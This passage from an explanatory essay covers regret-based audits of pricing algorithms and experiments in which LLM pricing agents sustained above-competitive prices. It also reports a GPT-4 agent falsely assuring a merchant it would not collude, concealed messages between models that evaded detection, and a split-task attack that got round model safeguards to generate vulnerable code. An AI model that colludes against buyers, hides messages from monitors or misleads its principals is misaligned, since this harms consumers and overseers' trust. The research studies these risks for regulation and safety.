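2. The regulator estimates what the seller would have sold at other prices, by dividing each observed quantity by the probability of the price charged. Suppose the algorithm had a 1% chance of charging $0.50, did so and sold 0.5 units. The regulator enters 50 units at $0.50 for that round, and zero for rounds in which the seller charged something else. Over many rounds the average comes out right.
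3. For every price p the seller used, the regulator finds the replacement q that would have earned the most. The seller's regret is the average over all rounds of (q − cost) × sales at q − (p − cost) × sales at p.
4. The regulator usually doesn't know the seller's cost, so it repeats the calculation for every cost in a plausible range and keeps the lowest regret.
5. The regulator adds a margin for statistical error. The seller passes if the total is no more than twice a target level.

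A no-swap-regret algorithm is one whose regret in step 3 shrinks to zero over time. Replacing prices one at a time matters when a seller has private information. Hartline and colleagues describe a seller that can recognise customers unwilling to pay much. It charges them 0.30 and charges everyone else 0.66, the same as its competitor. No single price would earn more than this combination, so a test that considered only single-price alternatives would pass the seller. But the seller would have earned more by charging 0.60 whenever it charged 0.66, and the audit detects that.

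### Would two sellers charging 0.80 fail?

By the definition of regret, the UCB sellers would fail an audit with a regret target of 0.01, although this is an inference and not a finding of Hartline and colleagues. If two sellers with zero costs both charge 0.80, either could have earned 0.064 more per round by charging about 0.53. That difference is each seller's regret, and it does not shrink as long as both keep charging 0.80.

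That assumes the regulator knows that their costs are zero. If it has to allow for higher costs, step 4 works in the sellers' favour:

| Highest cost the regulator considers plausible | Best price against a competitor at 0.80 | Lowest regret for a seller at 0.80 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.53 | 0.064 |
| 0.20 | 0.63 | 0.025 |
| 0.40 | 0.73 | 0.004 |
| 0.53 | 0.80 | 0 |

At a cost of about 0.53, the price of 0.80 is exactly the competitive price, so nothing in the seller's records looks wrong. Hartline (2026), in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, reports that simulated Q-learning sellers have passed the audit in the same way. Better cost data would help, and Hartline and colleagues suggest that regulators could require prices to be competitive at the reported costs when sellers report their costs to a platform that supplies their pricing algorithm.

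A second difficulty is that UCB does not draw prices at random. It gives one price a probability of 1 and all others a probability of 0, which makes the error margin in step 5 infinite. A UCB seller would fail the audit even in a noisy market where its prices were nearly competitive. It could fix this by charging a random price in a small share of rounds. In the version that Hartline and colleagues describe, the original algorithm skips those rounds. If the algorithm also learned from them, the trials needed for the audit might themselves lower prices.

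The amount of data is a more serious obstacle. The number of rounds that guarantees a reliable result is

2 ln(2k² / α) × (k × highest price / r)² × (1/m + 1)²

where k is the number of possible prices, α the accepted risk of error, r the target regret and m the smallest probability the algorithm ever gives to a price. With 91 prices up to $1.00, random trials in 1% of rounds, a target of 0.01 and a 5% risk of error, this comes to about 170 quadrillion rounds. The simulations ran for two million. A seller with much less data would fail however well it behaved, because the error margin counts against it. Using fewer prices and more frequent trials reduces the number considerably, but the original audit is not practical for a retailer that prices to the cent.

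Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined*, removed the need to give every price some probability. Their version assigns the seller the highest regret compatible with its data. A seller that has long charged 0.80 and has hardly ever tried 0.53 could not benefit from its lack of evidence, because its records would not rule out that 0.53 was far more profitable.

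### High prices when only one seller would pass

The audit guarantees competitive prices only if both sellers pass it. In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats*, Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues proved the result Pai commented on, that prices stay high when a no-swap-regret seller faces one that prices at random. In their main model, one seller commits to a learning algorithm and the other then chooses how to price against it.

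Prices stay high even if the second seller doesn't find the ideal probabilities, as long as it earns at least as much as it would by pricing at random. This holds when the first seller uses any algorithm from a wider class with a weaker guarantee. Both sellers share in the profits. Numerical evidence from Arunachaleswaran and colleagues indicates that these prices are at least about 74% of the monopoly price.

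An audit of both sellers would fail the second because it often charges a price that is not its best reply in that round. Yet it may be maximising its long-run profit against the algorithm it faces. It makes no threats and has no agreement with anyone, so it is hard to say what it has done wrong.

Hartline, who holds that collusion requires two parties, told Quanta Magazine that cases like this are not algorithmic collusion. He accepted that his rule would not prevent every bad outcome when approved algorithms compete with humans. His 2026 review relies less on the word "collusion". He argues that a seller that commits to a high price as a strategy looks the same as one that posts a high price out of ignorance, and that neither is behaving competitively. A regulator can require competitive behaviour without deciding which kind of seller it faces.

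Roth is less sure that regulators can tell which algorithms to prohibit. Banning no-swap-regret algorithms would make no sense, because prices fall if everyone uses them, and fixed random pricing could be a natural choice for a seller on a site like Amazon. He told Quanta Magazine that the main lesson of the work is how hard it is to work out what to prohibit.

The two UCB sellers are an easier case. Each could earn more by undercutting the other, so with known costs and enough data both would fail the audit, and nobody would have to prove that they had colluded. But such a rule also makes poor pricing itself unlawful. A small shop whose software follows a crude fixed rule could fail the same audit even if it had raised prices only for its own customers.

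## What the pricing case shows about governing AI agents

Pai's papers on algorithmic collusion are about pricing. In *Joining Paradigm as Research Advisor* (2025), a post about his part-time role at a crypto investment firm, he described his focus as game theory and mechanism design. Any lesson for AI agents in general, meaning systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, is other people's inference. Most current agents run on large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT.

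### What carries over

UCB works toward the goal its owner set, yet buyers can end up paying close to the joint-monopoly price. In AI safety, alignment usually means getting a system to act on the values and preferences of the person or firm it works for. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) argues that this is not enough once agents interact, because even capable, aligned agents with very similar goals can produce disastrous results together. The pricing case is simpler, since neither program's goal included the buyers' interests.

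Hammond and colleagues define AI collusion as unwanted cooperation between AI systems, and accept that it may be hard to speak of simple systems intending to collude. They also note that two systems' decisions can be correlated through a common process as well as through communication. With UCB, the correlation comes from a common process.

The sellers have little reason to correct the fault, because they earn more than they would under competition. In contrast, two pricing bots on Amazon reacted to each other in 2011 until both had raised their prices for a biology textbook to $24 million. Neither seller could profit from that, so both had a reason to step in. The UCB result is a better guide to failures that harm outsiders and benefit the deployers than to failures like the Amazon one.

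Testing one program alone would not reveal the problem, since UCB works well for a seller without competitors. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) found the same pattern with OpenAI's language model GPT-4 in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*. They chose GPT-4 for their pricing experiments because it did best in a market with a single seller, but two competing GPT-4 agents charged prices above the competitive level.

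Someone looking for bad intent would find none in UCB's formula or in its owner's instructions. With a language model, asking about intent could even give false reassurance. Fish and colleagues describe an honest merchant who asks a chatbot whether it would lead the business into collusion. When they asked GPT-4 this question, it answered that it would not.

### Where language models differ

UCB has no language, no knowledge of the law and no plan, and anyone can read its goal in the formula. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) likens training a model with rewards to writing a contract. Designers cannot specify everything they want, so nobody can be sure what the finished system is optimising. It is therefore harder to tell whether a language-model agent is pursuing the goal it was given.

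Language-model agents can also communicate. Fish and colleagues cite an experiment by the company Andon Labs in which models colluded by communicating through channels other than prices. Such messages might supply the evidence of communication that courts look for and that UCB never produces. But agents may be able to hide them. Hammond and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment in which GPT-4 passed concealed messages to another model undetected 26% of the time.

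### Do these agents punish, imitate or make mistakes?

The latest version of the study by Fish and colleagues, from August 2026, still centres on two GPT-4 agents. For 300 rounds, each agent set a price and then saw both prices and its own sales and profit. It also received the notes it had written for itself in the previous round. Nobody told the agents how demand worked or that their competitor was a computer program.

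Every agent had instructions to maximise long-run profit. One version of the prompt also included an instruction not to "take actions which undermine profitability". Another included a statement that charging less than a competitor usually means selling more. Across 21 runs with each version, both led to prices above the competitive level, but the first led to higher prices and to profits near the joint maximum. In February 2026, Fish and colleagues retested the first prompt with GPT-5.2. The average price was 1.79, compared with a competitive price of 1.47 and a joint-monopoly price of 1.92.

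To test whether fear of punishment kept prices up, the researchers returned to earlier rounds, replaced an agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and let it choose a price again. Its price rose by 0.039 on average. Sentences about undercutting lowered it by 0.038. The plans therefore affected prices, and worry about price wars partly explains why prices stayed high.

Actual punishment was weak. Under the prompt that led to higher prices, an agent typically followed a competitor's ten-cent cut with a cut of about one cent in the next round. The fitted equation implies that the response would grow to only about two cents if the competitor kept its price down. An agent that partly imitated its competitor would produce the same pattern. The study offers stronger evidence that agents expected punishment than that they carried it out.

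Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1, a Chinese model, and tested three remedies. He measured prices with an index:

collusion index = (average price − competitive price) / (joint-monopoly price − competitive price)

The results for the prompt that led to higher prices were:

| Remedy | Average price | Collusion index | Runs above the competitive price |
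|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.730 | 0.569 | 7 of 7 |
| Warning in the prompt | 1.582 | 0.242 | 6 of 7 |
| Simulated damages | 1.508 | 0.080 | 3 of 7 |
| Third seller with random prices | 1.325 | −0.367 | 0 of 7 |

The last row uses different benchmarks, because a third seller lowers the competitive price itself. The warning told agents that an antitrust regulator was monitoring the market and might impose penalties for sustained high prices. The simulated regulator never announced itself. In each round it calculated

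overcharge = (seller's price − competitive price) × sales

damages owed = 0.9 × damages owed last round + 0.15 × overcharge

penalty = chance of detection × damages owed

and subtracted the penalty from the seller's profit. A seller at or below the competitive price had an overcharge of zero. The chance of detection increased when prices had been high for the last 25 rounds, or had just gone up.

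With these settings, two sellers that kept charging the joint-monopoly price would face a 66% chance of detection. Each would keep about 17.4 of its 33.75 profit per round, less than the 22.3 it could earn at the competitive price. The agents saw only the reduced profit, and Garra found no clear sign in their notes that they had recognised the regulator. A UCB seller also learns from its profit, so this kind of penalty could influence it, but a written warning could not.

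Garra's agents seem to have imitated each other more than they punished each other. Their prices moved closely together, but the agents reacted more strongly to a competitor's price under the prompt that led to lower prices. If punishment had been holding prices up, the stronger reactions should have come with the higher prices. Garra did not repeat the test of replacing agents' plans. He ran each condition seven times and calls the results exploratory.

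In *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026), four sellers competed for 200 rounds, using the cheapest models from four companies with reasoning set to the minimum. The competitive price was 1.33 and the joint-monopoly price was 2.05. Lee ran each combination of models 20 times. The first two columns of figures below cover markets where all four sellers used the same model, and the last covers all markets that included that model.

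| Model | Average price | Share of the possible gain from collusion | Chance of a price cut after a competitor newly undercuts, rounds 31–200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.91 | 79% | 18% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 2.29 | 72% | 22% |
| DeepSeek Flash | 1.51 | 24% | 31% |
| GPT-5 nano | 2.62 | −15% | 30% |

Claude and Gemini agents rarely responded to a late price cut by cutting their own prices, so punishment does not explain their high prices well. Gemini always opened at 3.00 and Claude at 2.50. Prices then fell for about 30 rounds and, in most runs, leveled off while still high.

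Some outcomes were plain mistakes. In four of the 20 all-Gemini runs, the price stayed at 3.00, where each seller earned less than half its competitive profit. In their notes, the agents described this as a stable cooperative equilibrium. The GPT agents mostly followed one another, and in 14 of 20 runs their prices drifted to between 2.8 and 3.2. Buyers were worse off than under a cartel, and the sellers gained nothing from the high prices.

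Markets with mixed models were not significantly less collusive on average than markets with a single model, although the market in which each seller used a different model was significantly less collusive. In the research on UCB, by contrast, pairing different algorithms often restored competition. According to Lee, *Institutional AI* (2026) also found that, in markets where sellers chose quantities instead of prices, pairing models from different companies did not reliably disrupt collusion. External enforcement reduced collusion in those markets, but a prohibition in the prompt did not.

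### Testing agents in groups

The experiments support testing agents together. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026), a review of safety tests, likewise concludes that tests of single agents cannot predict collusion or failures that spread from one agent to another.

Deciding which groups to test is difficult. Four models can fill a four-seller market in 35 different combinations, and Lee tested 11. Ten models would give 715 combinations, or 8,855 if each model could have either of two prompts. Lee's results also show that a tester cannot predict how a mixed market will behave by averaging the results for each model alone.

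Hammond and colleagues add that developers may need to coordinate their tests but hesitate to share commercially sensitive systems, and suggest that governments could help. Sharing information about pricing algorithms may also carry legal risk. Fish and colleagues quote a law firm's warning that regulators could treat public disclosure of such information as communication with competitors. A retailer can safely test its agent against copies of that agent and publicly available models, but probably not against a competitor's software.

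### Watching outcomes as well as intentions

Lee's data show how a regulator who relied on agents' notes could be misled. Across all markets, DeepSeek agents used the words "collude" or "collusion" most often, in 34% of their notes, although all-DeepSeek markets had the lowest prices of the four. GPT agents used them in 0.1% of their notes, and all-GPT markets had the highest prices. Profits would also have misled a regulator, because the GPT sellers earned so little that they appeared to be competing, and only the prices revealed the harm to buyers.

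The notes are still worth reading, since Fish and colleagues showed that changing them changes prices. They may help explain a high price once a regulator has found one, but a lack of suspicious language in them is poor evidence that a market is competitive.

### Making deployers answer for joint effects

Hammond and colleagues point out that under a negligence rule, perhaps nobody is liable if neither the developer nor the user of an agent intended the harm or should have expected it. This defence is getting weaker for pricing agents, because published experiments now show what can happen. Daniel Glad, a US Department of Justice official, said in 2026 that "'The model did it' is not compliance." But a small change in a prompt's wording can shift prices considerably, and an ordinary merchant could hardly be expected to know which wording is safe.

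It is also unclear how to divide responsibility. In markets with two Gemini and two DeepSeek sellers, the DeepSeek sellers charged slightly less and earned more. Lee observes that the firm that led prices up gained least and the firm that gained most was a follower that never raised its price, so a rule based on price leadership would single out a different firm than a rule based on gains. Hammond and colleagues suggest joint and several liability, under which a court can make any one of the responsible firms pay for the whole loss. Courts would then not have to identify a leader, but they could end up punishing a firm for undercutting its competitor, which competition law normally encourages.

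Garra's simulation suggests that financial penalties can work even on agents that don't know the rule. But his penalties reduced profit in the same round, while real damages usually come years later. An agent would learn from those damages only if its deployer deducted their expected cost from the profit figures it receives. Kolt (2026), who applies the law of agency to AI agents, argues that making these agents visible and assigning liability will require new technical and legal infrastructure.

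### Harms without a competitive price

One objection to all three lessons is that pricing is unusually easy to judge. Garra's regulator could calculate damages because its formula contained the competitive price. Most harms from AI agents have no such benchmark. For example, Hammond and colleagues worry that several recommendation systems acting on the same person could entrench that person's views, but nobody can calculate a correct level of polarisation to measure the harm against.

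Part of the reply is that real markets lack a known benchmark too. Researchers can still compare outcomes before and after firms adopt the software, as in the study of German petrol stations. Hammond and colleagues report that margins there rose by 28% in markets with two stations. Lee adds that the increase came only when both stations had adopted the software. Researchers could therefore identify the effect of joint adoption without calculating the competitive price.

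Similar comparisons are possible outside pricing. Hammond and colleagues describe an experiment on generating vulnerable computer code. The benchmark was each model working alone, which succeeded less than 3% of the time. When an attacker divided the work between a capable model with strict safeguards and a weaker one with few safeguards, the pair succeeded 43% of the time.

These comparisons show that interaction changed the outcome, but not whether the change was bad. That is easy to judge for higher petrol prices or code that helps attackers, but much harder when agents negotiate, share work or allocate resources, because people often want them to cooperate. Two of the three kinds of failure that Hammond and colleagues identify are failures to cooperate, so a regulator that treated every sign of coordination as collusion would also discourage the cooperation they want to encourage.
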